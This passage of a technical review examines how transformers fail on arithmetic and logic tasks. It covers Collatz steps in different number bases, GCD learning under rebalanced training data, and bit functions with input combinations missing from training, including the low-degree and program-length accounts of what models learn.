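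This is only indirect support for accumulated noise as the cause. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention inside the models, and a curve with two free parameters can fit many kinds of gradual decline. The data also don't show how the errors combine. Their variance would grow in proportion to c if they were independent and to c² if they were strongly correlated. Both versions fitted equally well on average, and Raju and Netrapalli chose c² because it made q easier to interpret. Even then, on a task that repeatedly multiplies and adds small numbers, q was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is hard to see why Flash would have about fourteen times as many plausible wrong answers as Pro.

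In a more direct test, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial before multiplying, which labels every digit with its place. Its accuracy rose above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. This is consistent with the model having confused similar tokens, but the new prompt also changed the method of calculation.

The formula also predicts average accuracy from length, so it can't by itself explain why ordinary, sparse and dense flip-flop strings have very different error rates when all have 512 tokens. To explain this, r or q would have to depend on the mix of instructions. The coin-flip account of carry errors has a similar limitation, since it predicts how often errors occur but not which sums fail.

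Flip-flops would allow a cleaner test of the idea. One could take a string that a small transformer gets right and insert more and more ignore instructions between the last write and the final read. If noise accumulates, the score of the correct bit should decline gradually before the answer changes. If a head instead switches to the wrong write, the score should drop suddenly, and activation patching could show which head caused the drop.

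## Failures on Collatz steps that need long loops

Adding rare strings to the training data reduced flip-flop errors more than any other change. In Charton's Collatz study with Ashvni Narayanan, models failed on a rare class of inputs even though their training data included hundreds of thousands of examples of it.

### Two loops in one step

The task is to compute a long Collatz step, which takes an odd number n and repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even. The step then halves the result until it is odd again, which gives the answer. The first loop runs k times and the second k′ times. For n = 7, the first loop produces 11, 17 and 26, so k = 3. Halving 26 once gives 13, so k′ = 1 and the answer is 13.

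Both lengths depend only on how n ends in binary. The first loop is the easier one to read. If x is the current number, the next one is (3x + 1)/2, and adding 1 to that gives exactly 3/2 times x + 1. So each pass removes one factor of 2 from the number plus one, and the loop stops when none is left. A number that ends in k ones has exactly k such factors to lose. Seven is 111 in binary, and 7 + 1 = 2³. The whole step is therefore:

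answer = ((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

The second length is less obvious. Suppose k = 1, so n ends in 01 and equals 4m + 1 for some integer m. The first loop turns it into 6m + 2, and the first halving gives 3m + 1. If m is even, 3m + 1 is odd, so k′ = 1 and n ends in 001. If m is odd, n ends in 101 and the halving continues, and the next binary digit to the left determines whether it stops after two halvings. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits always determine both lengths.

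Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, and so on. The same shares hold for k′, independently of k, so each pair of lengths has a share of 1/2^(k + k′):

| Binary ending | k | k′ | Share of odd numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 9 gives 7 |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 11 gives 13 |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 13 gives 5 |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25% | 7 gives 13 |
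| 10011 | 2 | 2 | 6.25% | 19 gives 11 |
| 00101 | 1 | 3 | 6.25% | 5 gives 1 |

### One more binary digit at a time

Charton and Narayanan trained models on this task in every base from 2 to 57, with one token per digit. Charton's slides, *Mathematical Discovery*, describe a four-layer encoder that reads the whole input and a one-layer decoder that writes the answer digit by digit. Each model trained on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10¹² and was then tested on 100,000 new ones. There are 500 billion odd numbers in that range, so a model could not succeed by memorising them.

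Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. To see which inputs failed, Charton and Narayanan grouped them by their remainder after division by a power of two, that is, by their last binary digits. In every base, the models learned such groups one after another, in an order that roughly followed k + k′, and accuracy rose in sudden steps.

Charton and Narayanan explain the steps in accuracy by supposing that a model learns to use one more binary digit at a time. A model that uses only the last two digits treats every number ending in 01 as if k and k′ were both 1, and every number ending in 11 as if k were 2 and k′ were 1. This is correct for the first two rows of the table, or 37.5% of inputs. Using a third digit splits both groups and makes the model correct on the next two rows as well, which raises accuracy to 56.25%.

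Finding a number's last binary digits is easier in some bases than in others. The last digit in base 32 determines the last five binary digits, and the last digit in base 24 determines the last three. In an odd base, a number is odd when the sum of its digits is odd, so even finding the last binary digit requires all the digits. Charton and Narayanan could not explain how the models in odd bases do this. Nearly all the separate models they trained to convert numbers from one base to another failed.

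### Right arithmetic with too few halvings

The answer to a long Collatz step is always odd, but the base-27 model gave an even answer to 25,082 of the 100,000 test inputs. These made up 88% of its errors, whereas a model that guessed the parity would have given even answers only half the time. Charton and Narayanan found that in about three quarters of the base-27 errors, the model's answer was the correct one multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two. In these cases, the model had done the first loop correctly but stopped halving too early.

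The base-11 model, for example, had learned only the first two rows of the table. For every other input with k = 1 or 2, it gave the result for k′ = 1. For n = 5, this pattern gives 4 instead of 1, because the first loop produces 8 and the model halves it once instead of three times. The base-27 model had learned up to three halvings for k = 1, two for k = 2, and one for k = 3 and k = 4. Its pattern gives the correct result for n = 5 but fails when k = 1 and k′ is 4 or more.

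Charton and Narayanan call the remaining failures hard errors. In these, k is greater than the length of any first loop the model has learned, and the model usually answers with the longest first loop it has learned and a single halving. With the base-11 pattern, the first loop for n = 7 stops at 17 instead of 26. Half of 17 is not a whole number, so the model has to round, and its answer is about two thirds of the correct 13. This rule accounted for 92% of the hard errors in base 27.

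If a model uses a fixed number of binary digits and follows these rules, the share of each kind of answer follows from the frequencies of k and k′. The table compares these predictions with the results in six odd bases:

| Base | Binary digits used | Accuracy: predicted | Accuracy: measured | Power-of-two errors: predicted | Power-of-two errors: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
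| 11 | 2 | 37.5% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 56.3% | 55.4% | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| 27 | 4 | 71.9% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| 9 | 5 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| 33 | 6 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

The number of binary digits is chosen to match each model's accuracy, so the match in accuracy is weak evidence. The share of power-of-two errors is a better test because nothing is adjusted to fit it, and the predicted share is within about one percentage point of the observed share in every base.

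Models in even bases make a slightly different error. In an even base, odd numbers end in an odd digit, and these models almost always output a number that does. If such a model halves too few times, the result should be even, but the model outputs a nearby odd number. For n = 5, that might be 3 or 5 instead of 4. In base 26, 6,004 of the 10,675 errors were near-misses of this kind. In another 2,322, the model also left off the last digit, which made the number about 26 times smaller.

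### What still fails at 99.7%

Most of these models are too inaccurate for their errors to count as residual failures, but the models in bases 24 and 32 are accurate enough. The base-32 model got 265 of the 100,000 test inputs wrong, including all 212 with k above 9. These inputs are easy to recognise in base 32, because a number that ends in ten binary ones has 31 as each of its last two digits.

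Only 1 odd number in 512 has k above 9, so a test of this size should include about 195 such inputs, close to the actual 212. Though rare, these inputs should have appeared about 586,000 times in the 300 million training examples. A test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 14% chance of including none of them, so ordinary testing would probably reveal the failure, although it would hardly affect the overall score.

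Longer loops are both harder and rarer, so the number of training examples doesn't settle why the model fails on them. The base-32 model got roughly 80% of inputs with k = 9 right (39 errors among about 195 inputs), after training on about 586,000 examples of that class. It had half as many examples with k = 10 and got none of those inputs right. These figures alone can't rule out that the model needs roughly half a million examples to learn a class.

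Comparing bases gives stronger evidence. The base-27 model should have seen about 9 million inputs with k = 5 in training, but it still failed on them. The base-32 model learned the same class from the same number of examples, so the way the numbers are written must matter as well as how often a class occurs.

In base 24, the model's errors also depended on the length of the second loop, k′. The model made 243 errors, failing on every input with k of 11 or more and getting 43% of those with k = 10 right. Charton and Narayanan break the results down by k′ for one value of k. The model got 14 of 55 inputs wrong when k′ was 1, 26 of 31 when it was 2, and all of them when it was higher. They label these inputs k = 9, but the counts fit k = 10 much better, because a test of 100,000 inputs should contain about 49 with k = 10 and k′ = 1, and about 98 with k = 9 and k′ = 1.

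The wrong answers of these two models differ from those in weaker bases. In base 32, 93% of them were within 1% of the correct value, as were 84% in base 24. One base-24 answer had ten digits, and only the sixth and seventh were wrong. A missing halving would double the answer, and a missing pass through the first loop would reduce it by about a third. Errors this small suggest that the model used the right loop lengths and made a mistake in the calculation.

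Charton and Narayanan's explanation, that the loop lengths are the hard part, fits the weaker models well but not the best ones. Models that only had to report k and k′ reached 100% accuracy in base 32, where both are visible in the last digits. Models that only had to carry out the first loop still failed beyond k = 9 in the best bases, after 400 million examples. With k = 10, the first loop amounts to dividing n + 1 by 1,024 and multiplying by 59,049. If a model has to learn a separate multiplication for each k, it may be failing at the calculation itself on the longest loops.

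### Training on more long loops

Charton and Narayanan also tested whether the models failed on long loops because such inputs were rare. They retrained the models on 600 million examples with two mixes. In the first, every k from 1 to 16 was equally common. In the second, the share of each k was proportional to 1/k. The values of k′ and the test inputs kept their natural frequencies. The first mix raised the share of inputs with k above 9 from 0.2% to 44%, or about 260 million examples. The second raised it to 16%.

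| Base | Natural mix | Every k equally common | Share proportional to 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 97.6% |
| 54 | 90.3% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 49.3% | 87.2% |
| 9 | 82.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

In odd bases, accuracy fell almost to zero with both mixes. In the 28 even bases, the equal mix raised accuracy in 6 and lowered it in 22, and the milder mix raised it in 12 and lowered it in 16. Charton and Narayanan conclude that changing the mix makes the models worse or, at best, no better. In *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, Charton calls the results "disappointing" and says that imbalance matters.

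Base 24 is an exception to this conclusion, because adding rare examples seems to have removed most of the residual failures. If the table rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent, an accuracy of 100% means at most about 50 errors in 100,000, compared with 243 before. About 98 test inputs should have k of 11 or more, and the original model got all of those wrong, so the retrained models must have learned at least some of these long loops. The longer training may also have contributed, and the paper doesn't report the retrained models' errors by k.

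In base 32, the equal mix instead lowered accuracy by almost six points. Inputs with k above 9 make up only 0.2% of the test, so they can't account for the drop. The retrained model must have made thousands of new errors on shorter loops, which had become rarer in its training data. Similarly, in the sorting experiments, enrichment fixed the targeted lists but raised the total number of failures.

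A smaller experiment shows a similar trade-off. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained models on a single Collatz step in base 8, with numbers up to 10,000. The answer is n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n, so there are no loops, but the second case involves carries. Adding more odd numbers with long carry chains did not help. It left accuracy on odd numbers at 91.5%, while accuracy on even numbers fell to 26.9%. Removing the long chains from training kept accuracy on even numbers at 99.9% but limited accuracy on odd numbers to 38.3%.

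Gomezjurado argues that the decoder is the bottleneck. After 2,000 training steps, a linear probe on the encoder's output could classify inputs as odd or even with 99.7% accuracy, while the model got only 38% of answers right. The model's accuracy did not jump until around step 44,000. In the main experiment, freezing a trained encoder and retraining the decoder from an early state gave 97.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for training both together. Two further seeds do not support this advantage, as retraining the decoder gave 62.0% and 95.9%, while training both together gave 94.4% and 96.4%. The probe results show that information about a class can be present in a model long before the model answers correctly, but they don't establish why the delay occurs.

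### Three rules for greatest common divisors

In an earlier study, changing the training data helped a great deal. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million. In base 10, the best model got 84.7% of random pairs right, but it gave the correct answer for only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100.

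Three rules explained almost all of the model's answers. It gave the same answer to nearly every pair with the same GCD. The GCDs it got right were products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, and a number's last digits show whether such a product divides it. For any other GCD, the model answered with the largest of these products that divides the GCD, so it answered 5 when the GCD was 15, 4 when it was 12, and 1 when it was 7.

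The accuracy was high because small GCDs are common. About 6/(π²g²) of random pairs have a GCD of g, which is 61% for g = 1 and 0.006% for g = 100. These shares add up to 84.4% for all products of 2s and 5s, close to the measured 84.7%. The paper's appendix predicts 88.6% because its formula for bases with two prime factors combines the factors incorrectly.

Charton then changed the training data in two ways. The first change made small numbers much more common, so that in 11% of pairs both numbers were below 100. The second also made large GCDs more common, with a share proportional to 1/g. The table gives the best of several models in each case:

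| Training data | Base 10: GCDs right | Base 10: accuracy on random pairs | Base 2: GCDs right | Base 2: accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% | 7 | 81.6% |
| More small numbers | 48 | 97.6% | 25 | 94.4% |
| More small numbers and more large GCDs | 65 | 94.3% | 17 | 16.5% |

Including more small numbers improved both measures. With both changes, the best models in several large bases got 91 of the 100 GCDs right. The second change usually increased the number of correct GCDs but lowered accuracy on random pairs. In base 2, the model no longer learned to recognise a GCD of 1, which Charton attributes to a lack of examples.

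When all GCDs were equally common in the training data, the model stopped following the rules. In base 10, accuracy on random pairs was 81% after one pass through the data, then 6% and 4% after the next two. The model still could not distinguish GCDs such as 1, 3, 7 and 9. With natural data, it predicted 1 for all of them because 1 was the most common. When they were equally common, no prediction was better than another, and the model switched between them. After one pass, it predicted 73 for the whole group. Models using larger bases did better after long training, predicting up to 99 GCDs correctly.

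The study also shows that a class can look unlearnable shortly before a model learns it. In base 1000, accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 was still 0.2% after 188 passes, by which time the model should have seen about 3.8 million such pairs. Five passes later, accuracy was 93%. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) reports a similar jump, with its models learning all four moduli divisible by 23 within 25 passes. So a model that fails on a class after 586,000 examples might still learn it with longer training.

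### Why did rebalancing help in one case and not the other?

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measured success. The GCD study counted how many different GCDs a model got right, so a rare one counted as much as a common one. The Collatz study reported accuracy on random inputs, where learning every loop above k = 9 could add at most 0.2 points. By that measure, making large GCDs more common would also count as a failure in base 10, because accuracy fell from 97.6% to 94.3%. A Collatz test with the same number of inputs for each k might have shown an improvement in some even bases, but not in odd bases, where the models failed on almost everything.

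The two studies also added different examples. The biggest improvement for GCDs in base 10 came from adding small numbers, which are easy. The new Collatz mixes replaced easy examples with hard ones and kept the numbers large. With the equal mix, the share of inputs with k = 1 fell from 50% to 6%. Charton and Narayanan report no experiment with more small values of n, which would be the closest equivalent to the change that improved GCD results.

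Research on adding many numbers under a modulus also suggests that easy examples matter. Models in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) first learned sums in which most of the numbers were zero, and needed such sums to learn the rest. According to *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026), models trained without a bias towards easier examples can't even fit their training data in a practical time. This may be relevant to the odd bases, where finding a remainder modulo a power of two requires a similar sum over all the digits.

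The GCD and Collatz tasks also differ in how many inputs share an answer. All pairs with the same GCD have the same answer, so once a model recognises the class, it only has to attach one label to it. For long Collatz steps, nearly every input has its own answer, so the model has to both recognise the class and carry out the right calculation, which is harder for long loops.

Finally, an uneven mix may help by giving a model something to learn first. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models trained on two copying tasks in a constant ratio of 15 to 85 learned a general solution with all five seeds. The paper interprets the uneven ratio as an implicit curriculum that leads the model to learn the tasks one after the other. Difficulty can also affect the order. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), models learned the easier levels of a synthetic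 problem first even when all ten levels were equally common.

With natural Collatz data, a model in an odd base can start by treating every input as if both loops ran once, which is right 25% of the time, and then refine its answer one binary digit at a time. With the equal mix, this first guess is right for only 3% of training examples, which might be too few for learning to start. But with the milder mix, it is right for about 15%, and accuracy in base 9 was still only 0.3%, so the loss of an easy first step is at most part of the explanation. In slides on the model design, Charton lists how the learning pattern relates to the data distribution as an open question.

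## Value combinations that never appeared in training

The Collatz models failed on long loops even though their training data contained them. Training data can also lack a combination of values, even when each value is common on its own. A set of additions might include thousands of sums with a 7 in the tens column and thousands with a 5 in the hundreds column, but none with both. A model trained on these sums will still produce an answer when given a sum with both digits, but a held-out test drawn from the same data contains no such sums, so it can't show how the model handles them.

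### Three rules that fit the same data

The smallest example has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, which can each be 1 or −1. The correct answer is their product. Suppose the training data include every pair except (−1, −1). Both inputs take both values in training, yet at least three rules fit the data:

| x₀ | x₁ | x₀ × x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | Smaller of x₀ and x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
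| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never seen) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Infinitely many rules fit the three seen pairs. For any number t, the formula x₀x₁ + t(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) is correct on those pairs, because at least one bracket is zero, and gives 1 + 4t on the missing pair. More examples of the seen pairs would not rule out any of these formulas. The architecture and the training procedure therefore determine which rule the model learns. The counting program without a label for seven is different, because it could not have given the right answer under any rule.

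In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a pure case of this situation. They train a model on every input in one part of the domain and test it on the rest. They call success on the rest "generalisation on the unseen". Because the model has seen every input in the first part and fits them all perfectly, its errors on the rest cannot come from having too few examples from the first part.

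### A preference for low degree

One proposal is that, among all the functions that fit the seen data, a trained network tends towards the one of lowest polynomial degree. Any function whose inputs are each 1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it.

Abbe and colleagues use the degree profile to compare functions more finely. The profile lists, from the highest degree to the lowest, the sum of the squared coefficients of the products of each degree. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller sum at the first entry where they differ.

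For two inputs, x₀x₁ has the profile (1, 0, 0) and x₀ + x₁ − 1 has the profile (0, 2, 1). The smaller of the two inputs equals ½(x₀ + x₁ + x₀x₁ − 1), so its profile is (¼, ½, ¼). The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 has the lowest profile, so the account predicts that the model will answer −3 on the missing pair. An interpolator is any function that fits all the seen data, and Abbe and colleagues call the one with the lowest profile the minimum-degree interpolator.

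Such a function can also be right on some of the missing combinations, as in a majority vote among three voters. The correct rule is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). If the first two voters never both vote −1 in training, the lowest-degree alternative that fits the training data is ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃). When both do vote −1, the majority is always −1, but this formula gives −3 if x₃ = −1 and 1 if x₃ = 1. If only the sign counts, the formula is correct on one of the two missing combinations.

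Abbe and colleagues prove that the preference exists in the random features model, a simple network whose hidden units have fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, which set how much each unit contributes to the output. Each unit responds only weakly to products of many inputs, so building such a product takes large output weights. With d inputs, the sum of the squared output weights has to be roughly dᵏ for a product of k inputs. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest such sum. With 15 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, x₀x₁ requires 15² = 225, while x₀ + x₁ − 1 requires only 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. The proof assumes that the function depends on only a few of a very large number of inputs.

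The evidence for transformers comes from experiments on 15-bit strings. The models read the whole string at once and output a single number. Abbe and colleagues trained them to compute the product of the first two bits, x₀ and x₁, using all 24,576 strings in which these bits were not both −1. Averaged over ten runs, the coefficient of x₀x₁ in the learned function was close to zero, and the function was very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1.

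In another task, the correct answer is the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the string closed into a ring. Training leaves out the strings that start with three −1s. Unlike the lowest-degree alternative, the correct function stays the same when the ring rotates, so a preference for symmetry would favour it. The transformers still learned the alternative. On the missing strings, the product of the first three bits is −1, while its low-degree replacement equals 7. This error of 8 on an eighth of all strings gives a mean squared error of 8 overall. The transformers' measured mean squared error was 8.14.

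Abbe and colleagues then penalised the model for changing its answer when they shuffled the bits, and the error fell to 0.95. Rotating the bits never changes the correct function's output, but other shuffles can. The penalty therefore also pushes the model slightly away from the correct function, which may be why some error remained.

Even a small gap in the training data can make the lowest-degree function badly wrong. Suppose the task is to multiply all 15 bits, and no training string has more than ten −1s. The training data then include 94% of all possible strings, and every bit takes both values. Abbe and colleagues prove a lower bound that, in this case, puts the mean squared error of the lowest-degree function above a million. The multilayer perceptron they trained on this task learned a mixture of the correct product and low-degree terms. When they allowed fewer −1s in training, the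 mixture contained less of the product and more of the low-degree terms.

### Evidence against a general law

The models in these experiments can attend to every position, whereas most language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Abbe and colleagues also tested models with causal attention on the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two always 1 in training. The lowest-degree rule ignores the fixed bit and outputs the other bit.

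Without position encodings, the result depended on where the two bits were. In six of eight placements, the coefficient of the correct product was at most 0.15. It was 0.55 when the two bits came first in the string and the first bit was fixed, and 0.47 when they came last and the last bit was fixed. With a coefficient near 0.5, the two parts of the learned function almost cancel when the fixed bit becomes −1, so the output is close to zero. With position encodings, the largest coefficient was 0.17, so the preference for low degree mostly returned.

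In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) give a clearer counterexample. They trained a causal transformer to compute the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. Half of the training strings were all ones, and the rest had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 positions, so the last five bits were always 1. Half of the test strings were also all ones, but the rest had their single 0 among the last five bits. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data ignores bits that never vary, so it would answer 1 every time and get half of the test strings right. The transformer got all of them right.

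Zhou and colleagues explain this by program length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can easily compute. They propose that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. AND takes one line, which searches the string for a 0, and ignoring the last five bits would take extra code. The experiment is tiny, with only 16 different strings in training and five new ones in the test. It also differs slightly from a missing combination of values, because the last five bits are never 0 in training. But 0 does appear in other positions, and an attention head that searches for zeros can find one anywhere.

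The two groups do not regard their results as contradictory. Abbe and colleagues reply that AND is a boundary case because every bit in the string matters. In their experiment on the product of four bits with one bit fixed, a transformer almost recovered the correct function when the string contained only those four bits, but the coefficient of the correct product fell rapidly once they added irrelevant bits. However, that experiment used products, and for the product of two bits the preference for low degree was strong even in short strings. Adding irrelevant bits to the AND task would be a more direct test.

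Program length is hard to use as a predictor because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible. One therefore often can't say in advance how varied the data must be. The idea still guided them to a successful change in training data. They taught models to add with the highest digit first and a label marking each digit's place. Models trained on random sums failed on longer sums with the longest possible carry chains. When they instead chose the length of the carry chain uniformly, so that shortcuts no longer fitted the data, models could generalise to such sums.

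### The smaller of two numbers

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the preference for low degree can also fail when inputs have more than two values. Their transformer had to multiply two numbers that could each be −1, 0 or 1, and in every training example at least one of the two was 1. As before, x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits all the training data. The transformer instead settled close to a function of degree 4:

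½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

This looks complicated, but evaluating it on all nine pairs shows that it is just the smaller of the two numbers. The table compares it with the alternatives on the four missing pairs:

| Missing pair | Correct product | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

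The AND of bits coded as 0 and 1 is their minimum, so the transformers in both counterexamples learned the same kind of rule. RASP-L includes taking a minimum as a basic operation that one attention layer can perform. Program length could therefore plausibly explain both results, although nobody used it to predict the second one.

The outcome also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate ten times lower, the model had not settled after six million steps, though the product term seemed likely to dominate. When the inputs ranged from −2 to 2, with one input always equal to 1 and the correct answer constant, the transformer did learn the lowest-degree function, which is the constant.

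Pushkin and colleagues prove that the degree of the function a random features model learns depends on how the values are coded. If the values are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, the model again tends towards the lowest possible degree. The values 1 and −1 are the simplest such set, which helps explain why the rule works so well for bits. When the values are coded as ordinary integers, the model can learn functions of a higher degree than necessary.

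### Telling attention which positions matter

All these results concern the rule a transformer learns when nobody intervenes. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to change that rule on four of the bit tasks. They gave the attention heads a mask, which is a table with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of positions. A head multiplies its raw attention weight for each pair by this number, then scales the weights to add up to 1. They set the mask's starting values by hand to favour the positions that the correct rule combines, and let training adjust them.

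For comparison, they produced nearly the same starting pattern in two other ways, by choosing the initial weights from which the heads calculate their attention scores. The table gives the average accuracy on the missing inputs over five seeds:

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Pattern in the initial weights (two methods) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Sum of products of three neighbours | 4.1% | 59.1% and 0.2% | 99.2% |
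| Majority of three bits | 60.1% | 64.2% and 70.0% | 100% |

Patterns placed in the initial weights faded during training, while the mask stayed close to its starting form. Masks with random or uniform starting values left accuracy on the two-bit product at 0%, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. With a fixed, hand-made mask, accuracy averaged 80%, which means four seeds succeeded and one failed. The adjustable mask succeeded in all five runs, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

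The fourth task is a weighted sum of three products, x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, and training includes only strings in which x₀x₁x₂ = 1. The mask lowered the mean squared error on the missing strings from 15.0 to 5.4, which is still higher than the 4.8 that would result from always outputting 0.

The ordinary transformers in this study also fit the low-degree account less closely than those of Abbe and colleagues. On the weighted sum, the lowest-degree function would have an error of 19.3 on the missing strings, but the measured error was 15.0. On the two-bit product, it would have an error of 4 over all strings, but the measured average was 1.41. If the test strings were uniformly random and the errors came from the missing pair, the models' output for that pair was about −1.4. This is closer to −1, the smaller of the two bits, than to −3, the value of the lowest-degree function.

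Choosing the mask requires knowing which positions the rule combines, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. But the mask does not supply the missing answer, since a head restricted to the first two bits could still help compute x₀ + x₁ − 1. The method also helped when training data were merely scarce. After training on 4,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, 0.4% of the total, models with a suitable mask got 60% of the remaining sums right, compared with 1% for ordinary transformers.

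### When later steps reveal the missing answer

A model can sometimes give the right answer for a combination it wasn't trained on. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld feedback on the model's answers for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

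Similar inputs are misleading here, because changing any one of the three cells changes the answer. Gray proves that several methods that predict from similar examples, including nearest neighbours and common kernel methods, can't get the missing pattern right, but the transformer often did when it was trained for long enough. In the first 80 runs, which covered all eight patterns, 8 succeeded. In 60 runs that again withheld the patterns that had failed, but used more than four times as much training, 47 succeeded. This is evidence against a strict reading of the conclusion, from the experiment with a missing block in the addition table, that models may need to have seen similar sums.

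But the training data did contain indirect information about the missing answer, because the model predicted four steps in a row and a wrong value at one step caused errors in later cells that did receive feedback. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step never determines the missing answer and that two steps always do. The data therefore determined the answer without direct examples, unlike for the pair (−1, −1) above. With a related rule that depends on five cells, all ten runs succeeded when the model passed its predicted probabilities from step to step, but only one did when it rounded them to 0 or 1 first. None succeeded when the model predicted a single step.

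### One pair of operators held out of 49

Gray's other task comes closer to a true gap. The model receives five six-bit numbers, a, b, c, d and u. It must find two operators such that applying the first to a and b, and the second to the result and c, gives d. It must then apply the same two operators with u in place of c.

In one example, a = 12, b = 10, c = 3 and d = 7. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ, so 12 XOR 10 is 6. OR writes 1 where at least one number has a 1, so 6 OR 3 is 7, which equals d. The operators are therefore XOR and OR, and if u is 8, the final answer is 6 OR 8 = 14. Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray held out one pair at a time and trained on the other 48, so training still included each operator of the missing pair in the same position in six other pairs.

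Gray analysed four held-out pairs in detail, with three seeds each. Accuracy on the held-out pair ranged from 28% for a right shift followed by XOR to 73% for the easiest pair. Nearest neighbours and a simple neural network scored 0%, and kernel regression scored between 0% and 18%. The transformer had therefore learned something about the operators that transferred to new pairs, but not reliably. For each model, Gray used the saved version that performed best on an evaluation set. If that set included the held-out pair, these results are somewhat optimistic.

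When the intermediate result was not written out, average accuracy over the four pairs fell from 53% to 21%. A model that writes 12 XOR 10 = 6 can apply the two operators one at a time, and it was trained on each step in other combinations. Gray also changed c and d to fit a different second operator, and the model usually switched to that operator while keeping the first.

Some held-out pairs are easier than others to replace with a familiar pair that gives the same numbers. If c is 1 instead of 3 in the example, both 6 OR 1 and 6 XOR 1 equal 7, so the numbers fit XOR followed by XOR just as well. With u = 8, both pairs also lead to 14. OR and XOR agree whenever two numbers have no 1 in the same bit position, which happens for about 18% of random six-bit pairs (0.75⁶). A model could therefore find some correct numbers without having learned the held-out pair. A shift followed by XOR has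 fewer obvious substitutes. A fair test would count only inputs that fit a single pair of operators.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the idea of small steps much further in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer to run programs one small operation at a time. The programs are written in MicroPy, a simple programming language they designed. No training set can cover all programs, but MicroPy has only a limited number of operation types.

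Randomly generating programs gives little control over rare situations, such as a particular arrangement of unfinished function calls. Xu and colleagues added a second generator that first chooses the arrangement and then builds a program that reaches it. The trained model had 100% token accuracy on programs written by people, including binary multiplication. These programs had up to 7,552 lines of steps, compared with at most 128 in training, and almost no overlap with the training programs. Combinations that are new as a whole therefore need not cause errors if the model has learned each step.

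### Default answers on unfamiliar inputs

Models that choose among tokens can't answer −3 if they have no token for it, so their errors on unfamiliar inputs take other forms. The Collatz models often defaulted to the longest loop they had learned. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* describes what may be a simpler default in models trained to raise a number a to the power b and give the remainder after division by c, where c is at most 100.

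The study examined a partly trained model with an accuracy of about 30%. On 10,012 examples with the correct answer 91, the model answered 19 every time, but only 512 of these examples were distinct. When the researchers removed the repeats and generated more varied inputs with the same correct answer, the most common response became 1. The model still answered 19 on common inputs but answered 1 on infrequent ones. The researchers hypothesize that 1 is a fallback for rare or unseen inputs.

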